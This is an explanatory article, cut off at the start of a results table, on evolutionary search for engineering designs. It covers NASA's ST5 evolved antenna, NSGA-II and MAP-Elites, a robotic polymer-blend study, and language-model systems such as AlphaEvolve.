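# Evolutionary search for engineering designs, and how to judge designs that no one can explain

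## What evolutionary design search is and where it came from

Evolutionary design search is a method in which a computer generates many candidate engineering designs, scores each one, keeps the better ones and varies them to make the next batch. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or time runs out. Engineers have used the method to design antennas, electrical circuits, lenses and nozzles, and some now use language models to propose the variations, as Google DeepMind does in AlphaEvolve. People still decide what a design may consist of and what counts as a good one, and the search determines the form of the finished object.

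An engineer who needs an antenna usually starts from parts and arrangements whose behaviour the textbooks describe, picks one that suits the job, works out rough dimensions from theory and then adjusts them. She can say what each part is for, but she looks at few candidates, and most of them resemble something that already exists. Standard optimisation software does not change this much, because local methods need a first guess that is already close to the final design, as *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) points out. An evolutionary search can start from random candidates, and it keeps variations that improve the score even if nobody can say why they help. Linden, Hornby and colleagues described this in 2006 as automated cut-and-try engineering, in which an automatic search through millions of designs replaces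 an engineer's intelligent search through far fewer.

The method goes back to the 1960s. Two engineering students in Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, changed the angles of its joints at random and kept the changes that reduced drag. They called the procedure an evolution strategy, and Schwefel later applied it to a nozzle made of interchangeable rings. At the University of Michigan, John Holland developed genetic algorithms, which store each candidate as a string of symbols and rely heavily on recombining pairs of them. He published *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* in 1975. John Koza of Stanford University later extended the method to whole computer programs, an approach he called genetic programming. He also proposed a standard for judging the results, under which a machine-made result is "human-competitive" if it is comparable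 to something human inventors have patented, published or long struggled to achieve.

Researchers began trying these methods on antennas in the early 1990s, and in March 2006 an antenna became the first evolved hardware in space.

### The Space Technology 5 antenna

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission of three small satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms, that tested new components and measured the Earth's magnetic field. NASA hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antennas in the conventional way. Independently, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California evolved antennas to meet the same requirements. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) remark in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that this was lucky, because it allowed a direct comparison of the two methods.

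The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209, weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide. Some of the signal bounces back where a cable meets an antenna. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, which equals 1 when nothing bounces back. The antenna's VSWR could be at most 1.2 at the transmit frequency and 1.5 at the receive frequency. Its gain, the strength of the signal in a given direction, had to be at least 0 dBic everywhere between 40° and 80° from its axis, all the way round. An ideal antenna that spreads a circularly polarised wave evenly in every direction has a gain of exactly 0 dBic. It is hard to get such a wide beam and range of frequencies from one small antenna.

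Before any search could start, Lohn and colleagues needed an encoding, a way of writing down an antenna so that a computer can vary it. They tried two. One was a list of the coordinates of the points where a wire bends, so an arm of four straight segments took twelve numbers. The other was a small program in the style of the drawing language LOGO. The command "forward" laid down a piece of wire of a given length and radius, and three "rotate" commands changed the direction of the next piece. The commands were arranged in a tree, and wherever the tree forked, the wire forked too. Both encodings described a single arm, and the software then made three copies of it, each a quarter-turn further round, to complete the antenna.

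The encoding and the limits that the engineers put on it determine the design space, which is the set of all designs that the search can consider. Here the space contained only wire antennas with four identical arms, so the search could not have produced a dish or a three-armed antenna, however well it might have worked. The group chose this space from past experience with wire antennas, so a good deal of ordinary expertise went into the work before the search began.

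### Scoring and breeding

The evaluator is the simulation, program or physical test that scores each design. For ST5 it was the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a standard simulator that calculates how a structure of wires radiates. Including the body of the satellite, which is 13 to 15 wavelengths across, would have made the simulation too slow to repeat for every candidate. Lohn and colleagues therefore simulated each antenna as if it stood on an endless flat sheet of metal, then analysed the promising designs again on a sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top. They simplified the physics by hand, whereas many later projects save time with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that a computer learns from examples of the slow evaluator's results.

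The score (in the evolutionary literature, the fitness) combined three terms, and lower was better:

F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

The details show how much judgement goes into a single score. The VSWR term added twice the excess to any transmit value above 1.15, so 1.3 counted as 1.6. Values between 1.1 and 1.15 counted unchanged. Going below 1.1 brought no further benefit, so the search could focus on improving other terms. For the gain term, the program checked around the antenna in steps of 5° and added up every shortfall below 0.5 dBic. The requirement was only 0 dBic, and the extra half decibel left room for errors in the simulation. The outlier term added a further penalty for each direction in which the gain did not exceed 0 dBic.

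Lohn and colleagues also allowed for manufacturing errors when they ran the tree-shaped programs. The software scored each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and recorded only the worst result. A design that worked only if every bend was perfect therefore scored badly. As a side effect, antennas evolved this way tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

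The population is the set of candidates that the computer holds at one time. It numbered 200 for the tree-shaped programs and 50 for the lists of numbers. With the lists, half the population survived each round, or generation, and the survivors' offspring replaced the rest. Mutation produces offspring by changing one parent (here by shifting a coordinate a random distance, typically a tenth of the permitted range), and crossover produces them by combining two parents. A run ended after 100 generations, or sooner if the best score had not changed for 40 generations or the average for 10. The first design took about ten hours on 120 personal computers, according to a NASA release that SpaceNews carried.

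### From four arms to one bent wire

The best of the branching antennas, ST5-3-10, had four forked arms. Lohn and colleagues called its structure "organic-looking" and said expert designers would probably not have produced it. They built the antenna and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They reported that it met all the requirements, although its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would fix it.

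ST5-3-10 was going through flight-qualification tests when the mission's orbit changed. The original orbit was a long ellipse reaching some 35,000 kilometres from the Earth. In the new one, the satellites would stay below about 4,500 kilometres, and the antenna would also need a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of its axis. ST5-3-10 could not provide that, because an antenna with four identical arms has a null, a direction with almost no signal, straight along its axis. Further evolution in the same design space could not have removed the null.

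So Linden and colleagues changed the design space. They cut the antenna down to one arm, which removed the symmetry and the null with it, and ruled out forks, because branching antennas had proved hard to build precisely enough. They also rewrote the score to give each direction its own target, lower limit and weight. For most angles the target was 2 dBic and the limit was 0 dBic. Between the two, the penalty was the shortfall from the target, and each decibel below the limit counted three times as much. The penalty was then multiplied by the weight. At the transmit frequency, a gain of 1 dBic added 1 × 4 = 4 points at 70° from the axis, but only 0.4 at 20°. Because the satellites would spin at about 40 turns a minute, the engineers replaced the outlier term with a smoothness term, which penalised antennas whose gain rose and fell around the circle.

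The new winner, ST5-33-142-7, was a single piece of wire with several sharp bends in different directions, like an unfolded paper clip. Adapting the software and evolving the antenna took less than a month, and the search itself ran for days on a supercomputer, according to NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, a page on the mission's website. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that the antenna met the revised requirements.

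The evolved antenna then had to qualify like any other part. *Space Technology 5*, an account of the mission by Carlisle and Webb, two of its staff at Goddard, describes a full qualification programme for every component. Engineers then tested the assembled satellites for vibration, shock, electromagnetic interference and behaviour in a vacuum at changing temperatures. The three satellites launched on 22 March 2006, each with an evolved antenna on one face and one of the contractor's antennas on the other. The mission ended as planned on 30 June, and Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antennas were heavily used throughout and performed very well.

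### How it compared with the conventional antenna

The contractor had built a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound in a spiral around a common axis. This type is well understood, but unlike the evolved antennas, it needs extra circuitry to feed the four wires in the right sequence. Linden and colleagues measured efficiency on a mock-up of the satellite. It was 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas.

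Those figures probably overstate the evolved design's advantage. Carlisle and Webb mention that the helix had a beam shaped for the original orbit, so the comparison seems to be between an antenna made for an abandoned plan and one made for the new plan. The first-round comparison is also open to question. In their 2004 entry for a prize, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's antenna had missed the mission requirements and theirs had met them. That is strictly true, but the mission had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain far out to the side. Its managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to that pattern, and the contractor designed for it. In 2008 the group called their first antennas "comparable" to the helix, whereas Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, say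 that both "outperformed" it. "Comparable" is the safer word, and it was enough to meet Koza's standard. The entry won a gold award at the first Humies (2004), an annual prize for human-competitive results.

The case for the method is stronger on labour. The group estimated that the first evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The ease of redesign matters more, because once the encoding, simulator and score existed, the group could adapt the antenna to a new orbit by editing them and running the search again. Carlisle and Webb, who were reporting on the whole mission and had no special stake in the antenna, rate this quick and cheap redesign as its most significant advantage.

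### Five steps and two errors

The ST5 engineers went through most of the stages that any such project requires. They chose a design space, an encoding, an evaluator and a score, ran the search, and checked the winner, first with a more realistic simulation and then in the chamber. The mission's managers decided to fly it. People still make that decision even when the measurements are good. When the same group later evolved an antenna for a NASA communications satellite, the measured results largely matched the simulation, and Linden and colleagues left that mission's managers to choose between their design and a human-designed one.

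The ST5 group mostly skipped explaining the design, the step between checking and deciding. They could say why the antenna had one arm instead of four, but they gave no reason for any particular bend in the wire. Reading the winning program would not have helped much, because the one behind ST5-3-10 contained runs of up to a dozen rotation commands where two would have been enough. An opaque design is one whose performance engineers can measure but which no one can readily explain. The ST5 wire is a mild example, since it is one piece of metal and a standard simulator predicts its behaviour well. Some recent radio chips are far more opaque.

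Opacity makes it harder to decide whether to use a design, and the decision can be wrong in two ways. A false rejection is turning down a design that works. The ST5 managers would have made one if they had compared the crooked wire antenna with the neat helix and rejected it for lack of an explanation. A false acceptance is using a design that does not work, usually because its score left something out. ST5-3-10 was nearly a false acceptance. Its score did not include the signal along the axis, because the original orbit did not require any. If nobody had rechecked the requirements when the orbit changed, the antenna would have kept its excellent score and flown with its null in the middle of the cone that the new orbit required it to cover.

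## Setting up and running a population search

To run a population search, an engineer has to decide what to reward and what to forbid, how to represent designs, how to test them, how many to keep, how strongly to favour the best ones, how to vary them and when to stop. Optimisation software has default settings for the later choices, and engineers often leave them unchanged. Some of the experiments below suggest that they can miss better designs as a result.

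### Objectives and constraints

An objective is a quantity the search should raise or lower, such as strength or cost. A constraint is a limit that a usable design must stay within. An engineer with several objectives can combine them into one score, as the ST5 group did, or keep them separate and let the search return a range of compromises. A combined score gives one best design, but the engineer has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another before seeing what is possible. To see the whole range, the engineer has to repeat the search with different weights, as Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Keeping the objectives separate avoids the repetition, but the population has to be large enough to hold all the compromises, and someone has to choose among them at the end.

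*Agentic Optimization* (Mashak and Schrum, 2026), which compares search algorithms on engineering problems, offers three ways to enforce a constraint. A penalty subtracts points in proportion to the violation, so exceeding a limit by 20% lowers a design's score by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 points. A "death" constraint gives any violating design the worst possible score. A "hard" constraint prevents the software from creating violating designs.

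Penalties keep designs in the population that are slightly over a limit and may be one small change away from a good legal design. If the penalty is too light, though, the search ends with a winner that nobody can build or use. A death constraint prevents that but gives the search no guidance, because a design that just misses the limit scores as badly as one that misses it by a lot. In one problem, Mashak and Schrum searched for a drug molecule that weighed at least 300 daltons (the unit of molecular mass). Random molecules averaged about 90, so a death constraint would have eliminated the entire first population. They enforced the minimum while generating the molecules instead.

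Deb and colleagues use a rule that needs no penalty setting. A legal design always beats an illegal one, and of two illegal designs, the one with the smaller total violation wins. The rule compares two designs on the objectives only when both are legal.

### Encoding and evaluator

The encoding limits the design space and also determines which designs are a single mutation apart. A direct encoding, such as the ST5 group's lists of coordinates, has a separate entry for each part of the design. An indirect encoding stores instructions for building the design, and one instruction can affect many parts. Direct encodings are easier to write and to keep within limits. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that indirect encodings tend to produce more regular designs and can improve performance. However, a small change in the instructions can alter the whole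 object.

The choice of encoding can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) switched to an encoding built on superquadrics, a family of rounded blocks and similar shapes defined by a few numbers. The same search then stored four times as many different robots. An engineer can recognise a poor encoding when most offspring are broken, mutations barely change them, or every run ends in the same family of shapes.

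Choosing an evaluator involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Mashak and Schrum allowed 5,000 evaluations per run on most of their problems. On one computer, that takes three and a half days if each simulation lasts a minute and almost seven months if it lasts an hour. A rough but fast evaluator therefore allows many more trials in the same time, but its errors can mislead the search. In the worst case, the winning design gets its high score by exploiting a flaw in the simulation, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual sign is that the score drops sharply when a more accurate evaluator repeats the test.

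### Population size, selection, variation and stopping

If a population is too small, it cannot represent all the worthwhile compromises and its members soon become alike, while one that is too large uses up the available evaluations in a few generations. Doerr, Krejca and Wietheger (2025), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes*, propose starting with four designs and repeatedly doubling the number. They prove that, on a standard toy problem with designs n bits long, this takes on the order of n log² n evaluations, compared with n² log n for the best fixed size. For n = 1,000, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constant factors.

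Mashak and Schrum let language models choose the settings for their algorithms, and one model usually picked a population of 50 instead of the default 100. This doubled the number of generations, and on two problems the algorithm did better with the model's settings than with the defaults. Mashak and Schrum think population size is the most likely reason, although they did not test it separately. But larger populations are sometimes necessary. Deb and colleagues cite a test function with many false peaks on which a genetic algorithm needed a population of at least 500 to find the best design in more than half of its runs.

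The first population can include known designs as well as random ones. On the drug problem, Mashak and Schrum found that every run that started partly from known active molecules beat every run that did not, whichever algorithm they used. This choice had the largest effect of anything in their study. The drawback is that the search begins close to what people already know.

Selection pressure is how strongly the search favours high-scoring designs as parents. A common method is the binary tournament, in which the software draws two designs at random and breeds from the better one. Larger tournaments raise the pressure. Many algorithms are also elitist, which means they keep the best parents alongside the offspring, so a bad mutation cannot cause the loss of a good design. Strong pressure brings quick gains, but it can lead to early convergence, where the population fills with near-copies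 and the best score stops improving. If the pressure is too weak, the designs stay varied but the average score hardly rises. An engineer therefore needs to track the population's variety as well as its best score.

Variation involves a similar balance, because small mutations refine a design and large ones can move it away from a dead end. Deb and colleagues tried their algorithm on a problem with about 794 billion false fronts, each of which looks optimal compared with nearby designs. The algorithm got stuck on one of them, but reached the true front in the same 250 generations when they changed a setting to make mutations larger. Crossover helps most when the parts of a design work independently, because a good part from one parent then stays good in the child. It does worse when the parts depend on each other. In another of the group's tests, progress required coordinated changes to all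 the variables, and their algorithm and two other algorithms all struggled.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, which also makes it fair to compare methods. Stopping when the score stalls, as the ST5 software did, saves computing time but can end a search that would have improved later. Deb and colleagues got clearly better results on several of their hardest problems after 500 generations than after 250. Repeating the search from different random starts is a useful check, because if the runs end with very different scores, at least some of them have stalled.

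### NSGA-II step by step

The default for problems with several objectives is NSGA-II, the second version of the "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm", which Deb and colleagues introduced in their 2002 paper. It compares designs by dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front, where improving one objective means worsening another.

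Each generation with a population of N designs goes as follows:

1. Pool the N parents with their N offspring.
2. Find all the designs in the pool that no other design dominates. These are the first front. Set them aside, find the designs that nothing dominates among the rest, and call these the second front. Continue until every design belongs to a front.
3. Fill the next population one whole front at a time, starting with the first.
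4. When a front is too big for the remaining places, take its most isolated members, using a measure called crowding distance.
5. Breed N new offspring from the survivors by binary tournament, crossover and mutation. In a tournament the design from the better front wins, and if both come from the same front, the more isolated one wins.

Take five imaginary battery cells. The engineer wants to store as much energy as possible per litre and to keep the charging time short.

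| Cell | Energy (Wh/L) | Charging time (minutes) | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 30 | none | first |
| B | 650 | 20 | none | first |
| C | 640 | 25 | B | second |
| D | 720 | 40 | none | first |
| E | 690 | 35 | A | second |

B stores more energy than C and charges faster, so it dominates C. A dominates E in the same way. D charges the slowest, but it belongs to the first front because it stores the most energy. Removing A, B and D leaves C and E. E stores more and C charges faster, so neither dominates the other and they form the second front.

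Now suppose that the pool has a sixth cell, F, with 710 Wh/L and 34 minutes, and that there is room for three survivors. Nothing dominates F, so the first front has four members, one too many. In order of energy they are B, A, F and D. The cells at the two ends, B and D, get an infinite crowding distance, which secures their places and preserves the full range of compromises. For each cell in between, the algorithm measures the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the range of the whole front (70 Wh/L and 20 minutes) and adds the results:

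A: (710 − 650)/70 + (34 − 20)/20 = 0.86 + 0.70 = 1.56

F: (720 − 700)/70 + (40 − 30)/20 = 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79

F has closer neighbours, so the search removes it, even though no other cell is better on both counts. When the search has to remove several designs, Doerr and colleagues recommend recalculating the distances after each removal, which spreads the remaining designs more evenly.

Crowding distance can fail with three or more objectives, even on easy problems, as *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) notes. With two objectives, designs that are neighbours on one are also neighbours on the other, but with more objectives this is not always true. Mashak and Schrum ran NSGA-II and three other algorithms with the same budget and population size on four engineering problems, including a car body and a power grid. NSGA-II was never the best of the four.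 SMS-EMOA, which scores each design by how much it extends the region that the population dominates, led on three problems, and no algorithm was reliably ahead on the fourth. Mashak and Schrum suggest that engineers choose NSGA-II largely because it is familiar and well tested. It is a reasonable place to start, but an engineer with the budget for it should try at least one alternative.

### Why a weak design may lead to a strong one

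The path to a very good design often passes through designs that score poorly, which selection by score discards. For example, a new bend in an antenna may make it worse until a second bend compensates, but a search that keeps only the best scorers discards the antenna after the first bend. The population then gathers at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to get free. They call problems of this kind deceptive. Three families of methods deal with deception by protecting designs that do not yet score well.

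The oldest way to keep a population diverse is to split it into islands. Each island evolves separately, and a few designs occasionally migrate to neighbouring islands. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a survey of mathematical results, reports that this slows the spread of any one design and so prevents or delays early convergence. *Chapter 4. Island Models*, from the Watchmaker software manual, explains that even a weak immigrant can be useful, because crossing it with a local design may produce offspring fitter than either parent. If migration is too frequent, the islands behave like one large population.

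Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, quantify the benefit of islands on an artificial problem with a local optimum that traps searches. A single search needs on the order of n^(2r) evaluations, where n is the length of the design's code and r reflects how hard the trap is to escape. Islands that all exchange designs with one another need n^(1.5r), and islands in a ring, each sending designs only to the next, need about n^r. With n = 100 and r = 2, that is roughly 100 million, one million and 10,000 evaluations. Real savings will usually be smaller because the problem was built to have this trap. Whitley, Rana and Heckendorn (1998), in *The Island Model Genetic Algorithm*, also caution that researchers often test genetic algorithms on problems whose parts can improve independently, which may explain some of the islands' good results.

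Novelty search ignores the objective. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Ordinary search scored a controller by how near the robot finished to the goal, while novelty search scored it by how far the robot finished from where other controllers had taken it. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Ordinary search succeeded in 3, which was no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

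However, novelty search needs a limited set of things to try. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could always do something new by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and ordinary search in 2. Most engineering design spaces are closer to the open maze, because a design can differ from earlier ones in endless ways without being useful.

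MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune describe in their 2015 paper, combines novelty with quality. The engineer chooses a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid. The algorithm then keeps the best design found so far in each cell of the grid:

1. Generate some random designs, measure their features and scores, and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
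2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a varied copy of the design in it.
3. Test the copy and find the cell that matches its features.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a worse design, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it. Then return to step 2.

A slow robot survives as long as it is the fastest of its height and weight, and its descendants may do well in a different cell. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four winning designs and found that their lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. They also compared methods on a task in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns, running each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and also found a better single network, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune called these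 results preliminary and noted that the task is deceptive, which favours any method that maintains variety.

In the superquadrics study, adding MAP-Elites doubled the number of stored robots again. This is partly because the method is designed to fill the store, but the robots' quality also did not drop. The filled grid is itself useful to an engineer because it shows how the best achievable score changes with each feature. The engineer has to choose the features in advance and keep them few, because with ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million.

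### What such a search finds that experts overlook

The ST5 antennas illustrated two advantages of evolutionary search over an expert. The search is biased toward familiar templates only as far as the engineers build that bias into the encoding, and it runs far more trials. A third advantage is that it scores the whole design, so it can keep a part that looks poor alone but works well in combination. People tend to improve a design one part at a time or assemble the best available parts, and both habits fail when the value of a part depends on the others.

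A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows this last effect. Guangqi Wu, Connor Coley and colleagues searched for polymer blends that protect enzymes from heat. The polymers were random heteropolymers, chains that contain several kinds of building block in random order. Chemists cannot predict the properties of a blend by averaging those of its ingredients. The preprint, *Autonomous Discovery of Functional Random Heteropolymer Blends through Evolutionary Formulation Optimization* (2024), puts the number of possible blends at more than a billion. At 700 tests a day, trying a billion would take about 3,900 years.

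MIT News' *New system dramatically speeds the search for polymer materials*, published in July 2025, reports that the group first tried a machine-learning model, but it could not accurately predict how well blends would work across so many possible blends. They then turned to a genetic algorithm, which encoded each blend as a digital "chromosome" and sent 96 blends at a time to a robot. The robot mixed them, heated them with the enzyme and measured how much of the enzyme's activity remained, and the algorithm used the results to choose the next 96. The robot could test up to 700 blends a day and needed people only to refill and replace the chemicals.

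The researchers still had to make the choices described above. They limited the number of polymers in a blend to make the search more efficient, and they tuned the balance between trying random polymers and improving the best blends from the previous round. They had to work on the evaluator too, including finding a way to heat the samples evenly. Coley said there were many such details to validate "before you can trust the information coming out of it".

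The system found hundreds of blends that outperformed their own ingredients. The best one preserved 73% of the enzyme's activity and did 18% better than any of its components. The preprint put the margin at 26 percentage points, so the gain itself is more certain than its size. MIT News also reports that the best blends "did not necessarily use the best individual components". *Finding new plastics* (2025), a trade-press article, makes the stronger claim that some of them contained none of the best components. A chemist who had tested the polymers singly and mixed only the winners could have missed some of the best blends, even if only MIT's weaker claim is true. Coley likewise said that it is easy to overlook underperforming components that turn out to be important parts of the best blend.

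The study is weaker evidence about templates, because the group supplied all the polymers in the blends. It also does not prove that a genetic algorithm was the best choice, since much of the success was due to a robot that could run hundreds of tests a day.

### When other methods do better

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each design, which makes it convenient but wasteful when more information is available. If the evaluator is a smooth mathematical model, software can often calculate its derivatives, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each variable. Gradient methods use these derivatives to adjust all the variables at once in directions that improve the score. Adjoint methods make this practical for large designs because they obtain all the derivatives with roughly the computation of one extra simulation, whereas testing 1,000 variables one at a time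 would take 1,000 simulations. For shaping a wing or a light-guiding chip component with thousands of adjustable points, a gradient method will usually reach a good design with far fewer simulations than an evolutionary search.

Like other local methods, however, gradient methods depend on a good first guess. They are also of little use when the choices are discrete, such as the number of arms on an antenna, or when the evaluator is a physical test or a program that gives no derivatives. Some engineers use a population search to find a promising region, then a gradient method to refine the design.

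Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each test is expensive or slow. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the score of an untested design and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function uses these predictions to pick the next test, balancing designs that look good against designs whose results would most improve the model. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, gave four software agents control of a robotic laboratory and the task of making an enzyme more heat-tolerant. The agents searched in different ways, but all four quickly arrived at heat-stable enzymes. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, lists the project as Bayesian optimisation and gives the gain as 12 °C.

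The method depends on a model that can learn from few results, which becomes harder as the number of variables grows. The MIT group's abandoned predictor had this problem. In *Seeking Precise Protein-like Functions from Random Heteropolymer Ensemble and through Dimensionality Reduction*, several of the same researchers (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describe Bayesian optimisation as the widely adopted choice for automated polymer experiments. They recommend genetic algorithms particularly when little prior knowledge is available. The choice also depends on how many tests an engineer can run. If the limit is 50, a genetic algorithm with a population of 50 uses them all in its first generation, whereas Bayesian optimisation can use each result to choose the next test.

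Each of these methods should also have to beat random search, which tests designs at random and keeps the best. Random search takes minutes to program and cannot converge early. It performs badly in large spaces where good designs are rare, but it sometimes outperforms more elaborate methods. In Mouret and Clune's comparison, random sampling filled more of the grid than the ordinary evolutionary algorithm did. In a fair test, both methods use the same encoding, constraints and number of evaluations, and each is run several times because a single run can be lucky.

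## Using language-model agents as the designers

The ST5 software mutated an antenna by moving a coordinate a random distance, and nobody knew whether the move made sense until the simulator scored it. A language model can propose the change instead. It receives the current design as a program or configuration file, along with the design's score and some earlier attempts, and writes a new version. An evaluator then scores that version, and a selection rule keeps or discards it, as in any evolutionary search.

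The model's knowledge of the field makes its changes less haphazard. A random mutation might enlarge a building's solar panels but leave the inverter, which converts their output to mains current, too small for the extra power. A language model can enlarge both at once. It can also use information that conventional algorithms ignore, such as an error message or a breakdown of costs. However, its proposals lean towards what was in its training data. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this constrains exploration more than in classical evolution, so the search loses some of its freedom to depart from familiar designs.

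### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) launched AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in May 2025. It grew out of FunSearch, which the company introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved short pieces of code, guided by a single score, and found new mathematical constructions with them. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole codebases. *The Little Scientist* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that follow the scientific method, reports that AlphaEvolve also handles several programming languages and several objectives at once.

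Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve customers to supply a description of the problem, an evaluator and a simple program that already runs. The program can be in Python or C++, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* also lists Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital circuits. Verilog code is itself the design, while in other cases the code constructs a design or searches for one.

Suppose the task is to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The program has to return the centre and radius of each circle, and one cycle goes as follows:

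1. The program database picks a parent and usually a few other programs to show alongside it. The choice favours high scores but also variety.
2. The prompt sampler combines these programs, their scores and the user's description into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model returns an edit to the parent's code. It might replace a regular grid of circles with a layout that has large circles in the middle and small ones at the edges. Google DeepMind uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to try many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for deeper suggestions.
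4. The evaluator runs the edited program, checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii.
5. If the program is correct and scores well, the database stores it, and it can become a parent in a later cycle.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database uses islands or MAP-Elites to keep its programs varied. Showing the model several programs at once replaces crossover, because the model can combine ideas from all of them.

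People have to do the preparation before the cycle can run without them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists who used AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so researchers outside the company mostly work with open-source versions. OpenEvolve reproduces AlphaEvolve's loop. ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, aims to use fewer attempts. It rejects programs too similar to earlier ones and sends more requests to the language models that have recently produced good edits. It has matched or beaten the best known results on several tasks with as few as 150 attempts.

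### Designed hardware and improved software

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system's first year and lists results in areas from chips to logistics. Only one of the three results that sound like engineering designs is hardware.

That one is a circuit in the next generation of TPUs, Google's chips for running AI models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called it "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. Google's engineers were evidently willing to use a design that looked wrong to them. The account does not describe the circuit, how much it saves, or how anyone checked it, so outsiders cannot judge how good it is.

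AlphaEvolve also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, which allowed Google to run complex molecular simulations on its Willow processor. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations that the processor carries out, similar to a program, and the Willow hardware itself did not change.

The power-grid result is further from hardware, because AlphaEvolve improved a neural network and did not design any part of a grid. Grid operators have to choose how much each generator produces so that supply meets demand without overloading any line. Google had trained the network to propose solutions, but only 14% of them were feasible. After AlphaEvolve's changes, over 88% were feasible, which greatly reduced the need for corrections afterwards.

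Google DeepMind chose these examples itself and does not report how many attempts failed. *Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a better-documented case of hardware design, in which parts of a processor were evolved as code. One part was a prefetcher, which loads data into fast memory before a program asks for it. The researchers used a hardware model to reject designs that needed too much area or power, because otherwise the search could have gained speed by adding memory. For the cache closest to the processor core, the best evolved prefetcher gave 4.9% more speed than the strongest published design in the comparison on one core, and 6.7% more on four, but needed 3.7% more area. An evolved branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next, kept 97.6% of the performance of a leading design in about a tenth of the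 area.

These gains held up on programs the search had not used, but all the figures come from simulation. The evolved designs mostly combined well-established mechanisms in new ways, as one would expect from a model trained on the literature.

### Populations, tournaments and single agents

People describe very different systems as "agents that evolve designs". AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps a population of programs. Its language models only write the variations, and a separate evaluator scores them.

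Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses some agents to generate research hypotheses and others to criticise or refine them. A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares two hypotheses at a time, often through a simulated debate, and adjusts their ratings as in chess. This suits questions that no program can score, such as which existing drug might treat a disease. But the ranking agent is also a language model, so a high rating shows only that a hypothesis did well in the model's comparisons. Scientists still have to test the top-rated hypotheses in a laboratory.

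A single agent can also work on one design at a time, keeping each change that helps and reverting the rest. In *AutoEnergyDesign*, Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026) used such an agent to choose and size the energy equipment for an office building in Naples, aiming to minimise total cost over 25 years. In each cycle the agent reads the results so far, writes down what it will change and what it expects to happen, edits a configuration file and runs a full-year simulation. A separate script then restores the previous file if the cost is not lower than the best so far or if the design leaves some demand unmet.

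The group compared three Claude models with random search, Bayesian optimisation and a simple evolution strategy, running each ten times. The evolution strategy started from the same design as the agent, used the same rule for keeping changes and had the same limit of one to three changes per step. The main difference was that it chose its changes at random.

| Method | Simulations per run | Median final cost (€ million) | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there |
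|---|---|---|---|---|
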